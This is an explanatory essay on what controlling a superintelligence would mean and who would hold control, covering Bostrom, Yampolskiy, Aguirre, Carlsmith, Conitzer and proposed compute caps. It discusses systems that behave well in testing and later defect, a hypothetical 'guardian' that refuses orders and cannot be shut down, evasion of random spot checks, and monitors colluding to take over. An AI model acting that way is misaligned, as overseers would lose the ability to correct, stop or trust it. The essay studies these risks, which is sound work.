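# Controlled superintelligence: what control would mean and who would hold it

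## Superintelligence and the two questions about controlling it

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that would far exceed the best human minds in practically every field of thought. Several large technology companies say they are working towards it and that humans must keep control of it. This raises two questions: whether anyone could control a system so much more capable than its makers, and who should hold that control. The questions are separate because a government could have undisputed legal authority over a system that does not follow its orders, and even a perfectly obedient system could be controlled by someone nobody chose.

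### What the word means

The British statistician I. J. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, this machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good expected the machine to supply the method for controlling it, but that only helps people who can already trust its advice.

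Later definitions of superintelligence echo the philosopher Nick Bostrom's wording. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and Bostrom counts wisdom and skill with people among those fields, as well as creative work in science. A program that beats everyone at chess does not qualify. The 1998 definition also excludes companies and the scientific community, since neither is a single intellect and both do many things worse than one person, such as holding a conversation. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) uses the term more broadly. It lists "collective superintelligence" as one form and treats better organisations and networks as a possible route to it. On that usage, people might have to control a large population of systems rather than one machine.

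Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower threshold than superintelligence. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) gives the common usage, in which AGI matches human performance at all tasks and superintelligence goes far beyond it. Real systems are very good at some things and poor at others, so there may be no clear day when one crosses either threshold.

### How a system might get there

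The route that worries Bostrom most is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, in a repeating cycle. Programmers help with the early improvements. Later the system understands its own workings well enough to design a successor, and the successor, being smarter, designs a better one. Bostrom models the speed of this process as a ratio,

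$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\frac{O}{R}$$

where *I* is the system's capability, *O* is the effort going into improving it ("optimization power") and *R* is how hard further improvement is ("recalcitrance").

In one of Bostrom's worked cases, humans at first supply all the effort, a constant *c*, and *R* falls as 1/*I*. Then $dI/dt = cI$, so growth is exponential, and Bostrom sets the doubling time at 18 months to match the historical pace of computing. The system then begins to add effort equal to its own capability. At the crossover point, where it contributes as much as the humans do, the equation becomes $dI/dt = (c+I)I$, and the next doubling takes 7.5 months. Capability has grown a thousandfold shortly before month 18. At month 18 the formula gives infinity, so physical limits would have to slow growth before then.

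The shape of growth depends on *R*. If the system does all the work of improving itself, growth is exponential when *R* stays constant and linear when *R* rises in proportion to *I*. Bostrom offers his curves as illustrations and grants that nobody knows the real shape. He thinks a fast or medium transition is more likely than a slow one, but does not rule out the slow one. The speed of the transition matters for control because it determines how long people have to notice and correct a mistake.

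### Two principal-agent problems

A principal-agent problem, in economics, arises when one party, the principal, appoints another, the agent, to act in its interest, and the agent may not do so. Suppose a hotel owner pays a staffing agency to find and train a manager who will be far better at running the hotel than she is. The agency may serve its own interests, for example by training someone who will steer contracts to its friends. The manager may also run the hotel for his own benefit once he has the job.

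Bostrom divides the control of superintelligence in the same way. One problem is between humans. The sponsor of an AI project has to make sure that the scientists and programmers build what the sponsor wants. This problem arises mainly during development, and sponsors can address it with familiar tools such as background checks, version control for the software, and several independent auditors. These tools take money and time, and a project's leaders may skimp on them if they believe they are in a close race.

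The developers, in turn, must ensure that the system does not harm the project's interests once it is running. Bostrom thinks the familiar methods fail here. An employer normally learns whom to trust by watching people work, but a system that can plan strategically has reason to behave well during testing, whatever it intends to do later. He concludes that developers need a working method of control before the system becomes superintelligent.

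The sponsor's problem leads to the question of who should be in control, but is narrower. Bostrom's sponsor can be anything from one individual to humanity as a whole, and he analyzes whether the sponsor gets what it wants, not whether it had any right to be the sponsor. His own example, the Manhattan Project, had a long chain of control. About 130,000 people worked on the atomic bomb at the project's peak. The US military controlled them, the government directed the military, and the government answered to an electorate of roughly a tenth of the world's adults, which left the rest with no say. In slides for a later talk, Bostrom (2017) listed "scalable control" and the "AI governance problem" as separate problems to solve.

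### Terms for the methods and the stakes

*Capability control* means limiting what a system is able to do. The hotel owner caps the spending on the manager's bank card and keeps the key to the safe. For an AI system, Bostrom considers confining it with few output channels, restricting its memory or information, and setting tripwires that react to an attempted breach. But he thinks a system weak enough to be safe may be too weak to be worth having.

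*Motivation selection* means shaping a system's goals. The owner asks the agency for someone who takes pride in a well-run hotel, but an ambitious candidate can interview just as well as a devoted one.

A system is *aligned* if its aims fit those of the people it serves, whether or not they can command it. An aligned manager might refuse the owner's order to skip a fire inspection because he cares about the guests and wants to keep the owner out of court. The owner may be better off because he refused, but she is not in control of him at that moment.

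*Corrigibility* is a system's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown. A corrigible manager lets the owner overrule him and hands in his keys when she asks, even if he thinks she is making a mistake.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its owner to dominate all rivals. The manager has one after buying the other hotels, the bank and the local newspaper, and a letter of dismissal no longer has any effect. Bostrom shows how a modest lead could grow into such a position. If a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover point and three more to reach strong superintelligence, a six-month head start lets it finish three months before an equally fast rival reaches the crossover.

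"AI control" also names a narrower research programme on how to get useful work safely out of a model that may be trying to defeat its safeguards. The approach is like that of an owner who arranges the bookkeeping so that a manager who might be a thief can do little damage. The idea predates the current programme. *Superintelligence 13*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, had already proposed that someone "devise uses for a malicious but constrained AI". Researchers in this programme work mostly with present-day models, and success there would not amount to control of a superintelligence.

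Some critics think Bostrom overstates how hard the developers' problem is. *Superintelligence 13* cites two of them. The science writer Brian Clegg wanted more attention paid to pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. The technology writer Kevin Kelly called the matter an engineering problem and observed that no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted, which is no longer true after the incidents of 2026. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, makes a more theoretical objection. Economists have studied at length what makes agents hard to manage, such as hidden information and noisy results. According to the post, their work offers no support for the idea that more capable agents leave their principals catastrophically worse off.

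That is a fair point about the literature. But the agents economists study live among courts, competitors and police, and Bostrom replies to such proposals that legal and economic sanctions depend on a balance of power. A hotel manager who owned the whole town would not fear a lawsuit. Much of this dispute therefore depends on whether any system, or any company with such a system, would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

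### Control as a stated goal

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, said that the world needs the technical capability to make a superintelligence safe and called this "an open research question". Two months later, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to answer it within four years. The company planned to give the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team would build an automated researcher of roughly human level and have it do much of the work on aligning its successors, a plan similar to Good's idea of asking the machine. Both leaders left in May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

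Microsoft's version came in November 2025. Suleyman, who heads the company's AI division, promised "a subordinate, controllable AI" that would keep humanity "in the driving seat". Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that the company would prioritise human control over maximum capability. Suleyman distinguishes containment, which limits and secures a system, from alignment, which makes it care enough about people not to harm them. He wants both, permanently, but admits that nobody he has met has a reassuring account of how to achieve this. He therefore favours systems with restricted autonomy for particular domains, such as medicine or energy. These may well be safer, but they partly avoid the question of how to control a superintelligence, because a "medical superintelligence" does not exceed people in practically every field,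 as Bostrom's definition requires.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was gloomier in a post of 22 November 2026. The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* quotes him as finding it hard to imagine that humanity could keep control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". He rejected a "handover" of society to AI and asked the industry to leave its "default path". Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by the news site Common Dreams, pointed out that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or stop, or that governments should make it do so. In a post the next day, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang pointed to Meta's months-long delay of its Muse model and to Mark Zuckerberg's call for all laboratories to use most of their computing power for customers rather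 than for recursive self-improvement.

These statements are evidence of what the companies want people to believe they are aiming at, and of little else. They are also vague about who would hold control. OpenAI wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the limits of AI systems, but said it did not yet know how to design a process for this. Suleyman and Wang speak of humanity, which has no institution that can give orders on its behalf. Opponents of building superintelligence also talk about control. The Statement on Superintelligence, a public call of October 2025 for a prohibition, makes controllability a condition for lifting it.

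### Where capability stands in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released new leading models within ten days in November, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that he had used the company's Claude to find a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Common Dreams still called the claim unverified, but The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* relays a report in Scientific American that independent mathematicians consider the proof almost certainly valid. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic has cut the machine-checkable version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Performance in other areas is less consistent. Noam Brown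 of OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains", but Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds it bad at working out what its user wants. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, tested models on professional work from chip design to law, and the best scored 12%. Astra took the lead on that benchmark later in the month, though Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, judged it weak at software engineering. A low score on GDPx counts against calling a model superhuman in every domain, but it does not show how far the model is from a human expert, because the test's makers meant it to be very hard.

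People disagree about whether superintelligence has arrived or is coming. Elon Musk credited the Riemann proof to "super intelligence", Wang writes that superintelligence is arriving, and the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, whom Common Dreams also quoted, says there is no risk of its coming. Researchers do not generally accept any existing system as superintelligent, so all evidence about controlling one comes from theory or from weaker systems. A weaker system may let its operators switch it off only because it cannot stop them.

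## What it would mean to control a superintelligent system

An operator who can switch a system off has some control over it, but a company that promises to keep superintelligence under human control is promising more than an off switch. In ordinary speech, people control a system if they can set what it does, change it and stop it. This definition is precise enough for a lift, but it becomes vague when the system understands its orders better than the people giving them. Writers who have tried to make it more precise have proposed conflicting definitions, so the same machine can count as controlled under one and not under another.

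### How literally a machine takes an order

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy collected dozens of descriptions of the control problem. Some are about good conduct, such as an AI "doing the right thing", while others are about authority, such as systems that "remain strictly under human control". He combines the two in his own version, which is how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from an intelligence superior to its own.

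He then distinguishes four types of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives on to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, the passenger has said nothing, and the car stops at a gym because it believes he would benefit from a workout.

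At each step, the outcome depends less on the passenger's words and more on the car's judgement. When the car parks at the gym, it is no longer following an order, and Yampolskiy says that in this case the AI is in control.

Yampolskiy concludes that people cannot have both control and safety. If they keep control, they may give contradictory or malicious orders, and if the system decides everything, they have no power over what it does to them. But moving from explicit to implicit control makes the passenger much safer, and he gives up almost nothing, because he still gets his stop a few hundred metres later. The dilemma holds only if safety means no chance of disaster. Yampolskiy does say that there is no partial safety where humanity's existence is at stake, but by that standard nobody has ever safely controlled a nuclear arsenal.

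The four types also leave out how the system responds to a correction. Suppose the passenger sees the shoulder go by and says "no, here". If the car then pulls over, it had only misunderstood him, but if it drives on to the rest stop, it has taken the decision away from him, even if the rest stop is the better choice.

### Being able to correct the system

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) defines "meaningful human control" largely in terms of people's ability to correct a system. They must be able to comprehend it, modify its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives this definition in *Control Inversion*, a paper he wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology.

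Aguirre separates control from alignment, which he considers an imprecise term that people often confuse with control. A formal definition by Worley, which Yampolskiy quotes, shows the difference well. A system *A* is aligned with a person *H* over a set of choices *X* if

$$U_H(x)\le U_H(y)\;\Rightarrow\;U_A(x)\le U_A(y)\quad\text{for all }x,y\in X$$

where $U_H$ and $U_A$ measure how much the person and the system value each choice. In words, whenever the person likes *y* at least as much as *x*, so does the system. The formula contains no orders, no corrections and no off switch. Worley adds that the person must know enough about the system to believe that it shares his values, but that still gives him no power over it. A system could meet both conditions and take instructions from nobody, and on Aguirre's definition it would be out of control.

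Aguirre thinks control of this kind over a superintelligence is essentially unattainable. People would be in a contest with something faster and more strategic than they are. Even if its aims were perfect, it would be too fast and complex for them to follow. Competition also pushes developers to hand over more decisions and take less care. He grants that control might be possible in theory if developers built formally verified systems and expanded their abilities gradually, but he says this would mean reversing almost all current priorities. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies Aguirre has in mind. In *Import AI 435*, Clark (2025) conceded that the paper "gestures at some of the hardest parts of AI safety".

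The philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, gives a similar list but treats every item as a matter of degree. He asks how far a thing follows the controller's values, wishes or instructions, how well the controller understands it, whether they can monitor it, how precisely and how often they can intervene, and whether they can change or stop it. Control can also be more or less direct. A driver turns the wheel, while the owner of a chauffeured car only says where to go. Control can be more or less robust too. A skilled driver keeps control in bad weather or when tired, conditions in which a poor driver might lose it.

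Nyholm also points out that people may have different shares of control. An energy company's engineers might understand a system, a regulator might have the legal right to stop it, and the firm that built it might have the only working switch. Each has some control, but none has much. A promise to keep humans in control is therefore easy to fulfill if control is a matter of degree, but very hard to fulfill by Aguirre's standard, which a system fails if it lacks any one of the required properties.

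Philosophers of technology Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who started from the problem of autonomous weapons, set two conditions for meaningful human control. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The *tracing* condition requires that, for whatever the system does, at least one person in the chain of design and use understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it. A system that meets both conditions can still be under control even if it runs for days without instructions. Human approval alone is not enough, since a soldier who presses "approve" every few seconds without understanding what he is approving does not give his army control over the weapon.

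### Setting goals and getting them

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that people who warn about losing control rarely say what they would be losing. They think it is mainly people's ability to do and get what they want. Commanding a machine does not guarantee this, just as a farmer with a great harvest will stay hungry if he cannot cook. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and then to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and an honest lottery winner did not control the draw, because they could not win reliably.

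Control in this sense has four aspects. A person or group must be able to set goals, and new ones when circumstances change. They need a control loop, in which they observe, decide, intervene, and observe again. Their means must be varied and powerful enough to deal with whatever gets in the way (the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety). Finally, the goals of everyone and everything they rely on must fit together well enough. For example, a delivery firm's managers set the routes and leave the driving to the drivers, but the parcels only arrive on time if the drivers are also trying to get them there.

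Chin and colleagues argue that any claim about control has to name who has it and at what level. For example, managers may control deliveries while a driver has lost control of his working day. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it, such as when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts. And humanity might stay in control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

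This seems too generous. A dog that barks at the kitchen door for dinner reliably gets it, but nobody would say the dog runs the household. Chin and colleagues could reply that the dog controls whether it gets dinner but not whether the family keeps a dog. That reply is fair, and their point about levels matters because a superintelligence could leave humanity with plenty of control over everyday matters but not over larger decisions about its future.

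Setting goals raises another difficulty. In an online discussion, *Is "Control" of a Superintelligence Possible?*, the original poster suggested that control would be an illusion if the system understood people well enough to lead them to any choice it liked. One participant replied that a system might be able to manipulate people but not want to, like a genie that grants a wish in the spirit in which the person made it. The original poster doubted that this makes sense, because the system would have to avoid influencing human minds at all. That is too much to ask, since any useful answer changes what the person asking will do. But people can tell an honest adviser from a con man at least some of the time, and Chin and colleagues count it as a loss of control when an AI system entices people into swapping productive goals for unproductive ones.

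The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two sources of control. *Motivation control* means ensuring that a system's motives have certain properties, much like Bostrom's motivation selection. *Option control* means ensuring that the system's options have certain properties. It includes Bostrom's capability control but also covers the system's surroundings. For example, a better lock on a vault removes an option from a burglar without changing the burglar's skill. If none of a system's options gave it a real chance of taking over, the risk of takeover would no longer depend on its motives.

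One way to remove a system's options is to inspect its actions and block the bad ones, but the inspection has to be thorough. In Carlsmith's example, overseers check one action in a thousand, at random, and a system needs five bad actions to escape. The chance that they check none of the five is $0.999^5$, or about 99.5%. Carlsmith doubts that people with only weak AI to help them could reliably restrict a full superintelligence, however many actions they checked, because it may find strategies that they cannot recognise.

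### One order, three systems

Suppose a country has blackouts every evening, and its energy minister orders a superintelligent system to end the power shortage within a year. Here are three systems that do it.

The literal system has a one-page plan and a working off switch. On the first evening, it ends the shortage by disconnecting all the factories, which cuts demand to a level that supply can cover. The horrified minister orders it to reconnect them, and it does so immediately.

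The opaque system takes ten months. It designs new plants, negotiates contracts and makes thousands of adjustments to the grid every hour. It obeys every further instruction and would shut down on request, but no official or engineer can understand why it does these things.

The guardian also takes ten months, and uses methods that officials understand and nearly everyone approves of. In month six the minister orders it to supply her own constituency first. It refuses, and she discovers that nobody can overrule it or switch it off.

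| Definition | Literal system | Opaque system | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four types of control | Explicit control | Implicit or aligned control | Closest to delegated: the system decides |
| Five required properties | Controlled | Not controlled: nobody comprehends it | Not controlled: nobody can override it or shut it down |
| Degrees of control | High, except that it misses what she wanted | High for stopping it, low for understanding it | High for understanding it, none for stopping it |
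| Tracking and tracing | Not controlled: it ignores her reasons | Not controlled: nobody understands it well enough to answer for it | Depends on whose reasons count and what its developers foresaw |
| Setting and getting goals | The minister gets her goal as worded and damages a larger one, until she corrects it | The minister is in control of the shortage, and less surely of side effects | The minister is not in control, though households can rely on their power |
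| Motives and options | Its options are limited, its motives too crude | Unclear which of the two makes it obey | Only its motives protect the public |

The literal system passes Aguirre's test although it did the most damage. The minister could have forbidden it to touch the factories but did not think to. Aguirre's five properties guarantee that people can correct a mistake, but they do not prevent it. Some mistakes, such as disconnecting a hospital, can do serious harm before anyone corrects them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition handles this problem better, because a system that met it would respond to the minister's reasons for wanting the lights on.

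Their definition is less helpful with the guardian. The guardian's refusal fits the public's reasons and not the minister's, and most people would be glad of it. If its developers built it to refuse corrupt orders and accept responsibility for that, it might meet both conditions. But then it is at most under the control of its developers as they were on the day they released it, because they can no longer stop it either. If it one day refuses an order the public wants carried out, there is nobody to appeal to. It only makes sense to ask which person or body should have the final say over a superintelligence if somebody can have it, and with the guardian nobody does.

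So the power to override and to stop seems necessary, but it is not enough. The opaque system shows why Aguirre adds comprehension. The minister can cancel any decision, but she doesn't know which ones she should cancel. Chin and colleagues would call this a weakness in her control loop. She relies on the system's own reports to learn whether it is causing trouble, so she would mistake a fault in the reports for an absence of trouble.

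### The slow chief executive

Aguirre illustrates the minister's position with a chief executive whose company runs 50 times faster than he does and is also growing rapidly. While he sits in an hour's meeting, his staff work more than a week, and during his five-day week they work 250 days, roughly a full working year. He is in charge the whole time, but whatever he reads is already out of date, and the problem his decision was meant to solve has usually disappeared or grown before he finishes the memo.

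The figure of 50 may be low. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, supposes that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people. If the minister met once a week with a system that ran 200 times faster, the system would have almost four years of its own time to think between meetings.

Chief executives already control companies without making every decision. They set standing rules, appoint deputies and look at results. Shareholders control companies with one meeting a year, and the people who wrote a constitution may constrain a government for centuries after their deaths. The car owner in Nyholm's example does not need to be faster than his chauffeur to control him. Chin and colleagues similarly argue that one can control others indirectly, by setting constraints and incentives, without directing each of their actions.

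The slow pace of physical work also helps the minister keep control. However quickly a system designs a turbine, somebody has to cast the metal, ship it and pour the foundations. The minister can require her signature before each of those steps, and the system will have to wait, however fast it thinks. This takes time, and she has only a year. It also works only for steps that are already slow. An adjustment to the grid's software, a trade on the power market or a persuasive message to a junior official takes effect long before she can review it.

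Rules also go out of date. The company goes through about four working years in each of the chief executive's months, and it is growing throughout, so a rule about what the purchasing department may do could easily still be in force after the department no longer exists. This is less of a problem for simple rules, such as "stop when told to", than for detailed ones.

A more serious difficulty is finding someone to check the deputies. In a human firm, the auditor thinks about as fast as the finance director and can lose their licence or be taken to court. The slow chief executive can also appoint a fast auditor, but in the case Aguirre's story represents, that auditor would be another superintelligent system. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that only a superintelligent agent could stop another one. If so, the agents standing guard could cooperate with those they were guarding to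 take over, and the minister would have to make sure that they never did.

Delegation therefore answers much of the objection about speed. People could control a system that ran 50 times faster than they do if they had good reason to trust its aims and its reports. But Aguirre's story also includes diverging goals and narrow channels of information. Delegation doesn't resolve diverging goals, so it works only once somebody has dealt with them.

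### Whether people could give sensible instructions

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer supposes that a superintelligence is already willing to do as people wish, and asks whether people could give it sensible instructions. He worries that it would have options humans have never conceived of. No human can give an example of such an option, because giving one would require conceiving of it. So he imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and writes seven short memoirs by the human servants.

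The first servants build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters. They never study disease, because no ant could have asked them to, and when an epidemic kills the ants they keep building bridges. Others have more freedom and are rewarded for killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them beside the colonies, and then spear them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

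Several of the memoirs are about precautions. Some servants are allowed to study whatever they like in their spare time but keep to their old tasks, and they watch a fungus destroy the colonies. Others are only allowed to give advice, and they can tell the ants where food is but cannot explain infection. In another memoir, the servants are allowed to take any action that ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but they are not allowed to use an antifungal drug because it is too far beyond the ants' understanding, and the fungus spreads anyway.

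The last two sets of servants do far more. One treats the ant hill as sacred but may change anything else, so it fills other planets with laboratories that protect the ants from meteorites and new diseases. The ants stay on Earth and do not know what a planet is. In the other memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some would like to travel at close to the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop at high speed. The council's members are not sure about this, and Conitzer doubts the question has an answer, because an ant that understood it would no longer be much like an ant.

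The stories work well as a warning about particular precautions. Each precaution either withholds most of what the servants could have done for the ants or lets them do things the ants never asked for. Conitzer concludes that the alignment methods researchers can most easily test today are less likely to apply to a superintelligence. He acknowledges that many researchers may have a more modest machine in mind, such as one that is far better than people at engineering but not at everything, and that their methods may suit it.

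The comparison may also exaggerate the gap. Unlike ants, the minister can ask what the system is planning, what could go wrong and what it would advise if she hated the plan. A patient can give meaningful consent to an operation without being able to perform it or even follow the textbook. Conitzer finds it plausible that people could, with effort and help, understand enough to have a useful say, but he sees no grounds for confidence. He cites quantum physics as a hint that human understanding already has limits.

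How well the minister can control the system probably depends heavily on the order she gives. "End the power shortage" uses concepts that people have, and anyone can check the result by turning on a lamp. The ants got their bridges too, but they missed out on medicine because they had no way to ask for it. The minister would have the same trouble with an order such as "make the country flourish", because most of the important choices might be ones she has never thought of. She could restrict the system to methods her engineers recognise, such as cables, turbines and batteries. She would then give up some better method that none of them can imagine, though she might think that worthwhile. Conitzer accepts that people may settle for limits like these, as long as they admit what they are giving up. Suleyman makes this kind of choice when he prefers restricted systems in medicine and energy.

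For broader orders, Conitzer thinks philosophy becomes unavoidable. If there are moral facts, a superintelligence might discover them, and people could more comfortably leave the details to it. If there are none, nothing would guide it on questions that human wishes don't settle. He suggests that aligning a superintelligence very well might require solving every problem in philosophy, but he doesn't see this as a reason to give up, since computer scientists routinely find decent solutions to problems they cannot solve perfectly. If he is right, control does not ensure good results for the broadest orders. People can either keep their instructions within what they understand or let the system decide what they would have wanted.

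### Whether control is always good

Nyholm questions the assumption, which he finds in Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that people should have as much control over AI as possible. He borrows a safety counterexample from Yampolskiy, in which a car causes a highway crash by obeying an order at once, but his main argument is that the value of control depends on who is controlling whom. He considers self-control a virtue, and perhaps good in itself, whereas control over another person is usually bad in itself, with slavery as the extreme case. If an organisation uses an AI system to pursue its own aims, the system's activity is an extension of the organisation's, so keeping the system under control is a form of self-control. But if a system is a person, or represents one, complete control over it starts to look like mastery over a person. Nyholm calls this a control dilemma,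 because giving up control of such a system may be dangerous and keeping it may be wrong.

Nyholm is writing about humanoid robots rather than superintelligence, and he doubts that any robot will have a mind like ours. He objects mainly to the symbolism of owning something that looks and behaves like a human being and must do whatever its owner says. He advises against building humanoid robots unless there is a strong reason to. That would avoid the symbolism, and a system that runs a power grid does not need to look human. But it would not help if a superintelligence turned out to have experiences and interests of its own, since those would not depend on its shape.

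Vacek replied in 2023 that nobody wants complete control over machines or people, and that it would defeat the purpose of having an intelligent assistant. Limited but considerable control is enough, and parents, teachers and employers all exercise it without doing wrong. We even blame them if they neglect it. Such control is acceptable because the role limits it. An employer, for example, may check an employee's work but has no say in their religion. Chin and colleagues cite the exchange, and their position is close to Vacek's in that they do not require people to control AI systems directly.

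The reply shows that control over a person is not always wrong. But the employees in Vacek's examples can resign and the children grow up, while a controlled superintelligence would have no similar way out. If a superintelligent system were a person, keeping it subordinate permanently, as Suleyman proposes for his company's systems, would need a better justification than the comparison with an employer can give. If it is not a person, the minister may limit it and switch it off as she sees fit, and doing so could wrong only the people who lose electricity as a result.

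## What separates controlled from uncontrolled development

The minister in the last section gave her order to a finished system. Controlled development concerns an earlier stage, when people are still building the system. Development is controlled if someone can see the work, limit its pace and stop it. A system built this way may still be uncontrollable, and one built without these controls sometimes turns out to be easy to control.

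In the early 1980s, dozens of companies competed to sell personal computers. They needed no licence and had no inspectors, but anyone could turn off their machines by unplugging them. In the Soviet nuclear programme, by contrast, state bodies approved the design of the Chernobyl reactor and could have halted the work at any time, but the reactor's shutdown system had a flaw. As the control rods went in, their graphite tips briefly strengthened the reaction at the bottom of the core. When the operators pressed the emergency button on 26 April 1986, the power surged and the reactor exploded.

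A superintelligence could also turn out to be controllable or uncontrollable after either kind of development. Three companies might race in secret, and the winner's system might happen to accept correction. Or a national laboratory with resident inspectors might train a system like the guardian, which refused the minister's order. The inspectors would have seen it behave well in every test, then discover that it refuses orders only when nobody can enforce them.

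Controlled development is still worth having because it gives people chances to find mistakes while they can correct them. People disagree about what developers should have to show before they continue, and who should judge whether they have shown it.

### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably". The statement has 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

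The first signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to the launch announcement, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Stuart Russell, who also signed, said in the announcement that the proposed prohibition was not a ban in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. He has a point, since makers of aircraft and medicines also have to show that their products are safe. But a drug company can run trials before the regulator decides, while nobody can test a superintelligence without developing one first. Scientists would therefore have to agree that superintelligence would be safe before anyone had tested it.

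The scope of the prohibition is also unclear. The Statement's preamble describes systems that far outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the launch announcement requires only "most". A system that outperformed everyone on two thirds of these tasks would be superintelligent only by the second wording. The Statement also doesn't specify who would declare that a consensus exists. Such gaps are normal in a one-sentence text that people with very different politics had to agree on, but a law would need to settle both points.

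### Aguirre's limits

Aguirre is more specific in *Keep the Future Human*. He treats AGI as a combination of autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth) and intelligence (skill at mental tasks). A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. The program AlphaGo plays the board game Go very well but does nothing else. A system that matched or exceeded the best humans in all three properties could replace people outright, and Aguirre wants governments to prevent anyone from building one.

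His firmest limits are on computing power, which he measures in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations that a chip performs. Developers would have to report models above $10^{25}$ FLOP in total or $10^{18}$ FLOP per second. The law would forbid anything above $10^{27}$ in total or $10^{20}$ per second, at least to begin with. By his estimate, the lower speed takes about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the cap on speed allows roughly 100,000 of them. Running at that speed, they would reach the cap on the total in

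$$\frac{10^{27}}{10^{20}}=10^{7}\text{ seconds}\approx 116\text{ days}.$$

The cap on the total roughly limits how capable a system can become. The speed limit addresses the problem of the slow chief executive, because it restricts how far a system can outpace the people overseeing it. An inspector could check both without judging what the system understands. Aguirre would also build the limits into the chips. A chip might need regularly renewed permission to keep working, and whoever grants that permission could stop a model by withholding it.

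Aguirre acknowledges that computing power is only a stand-in for capability, which is itself a stand-in for risk. He cites a finding that image-recognition systems need 2.5 times less computation each year to perform equally well. If the most capable AI systems improved at that rate, the computation they need would fall about 98-fold in five years ($2.5^5\approx 98$). A developer could then use about $10^{25}$ FLOP, the threshold for mandatory reporting, to match a system that once needed the legal maximum. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and Aguirre concedes that at this rate the cap would not be useful for very long.

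Aguirre therefore adds legal liability. Developers of a system that combined all three properties would have to pay for any harm it did, even if they had not been careless, and a judge could order them to stop. They could avoid this stricter liability by showing that the system was weak, narrow or passive, or that they had sufficient guarantees of its safety. Developing the most capable systems would also require a licence. He wants an estimate of how likely these systems are to fail, with reasons to believe it.

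But it may be hard to keep the three properties separate. Aguirre admits that pushing hard on one tends to raise the others, and customers have reasons to add whichever property is missing. Mowshowitz writes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, "It is not an agent? We can and will make it an agent." A company could ask a passive system for the next step in a plan, have a simple program carry it out, and repeat. The law would have to cover what customers build around a model as well as the model itself.

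### Limits that developers set for themselves

AI companies have mostly tied their precautions to capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared three companies' policies and found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards fell short. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It required stricter safeguards if, for example, a model became able to help people make biological weapons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards were not keeping up.

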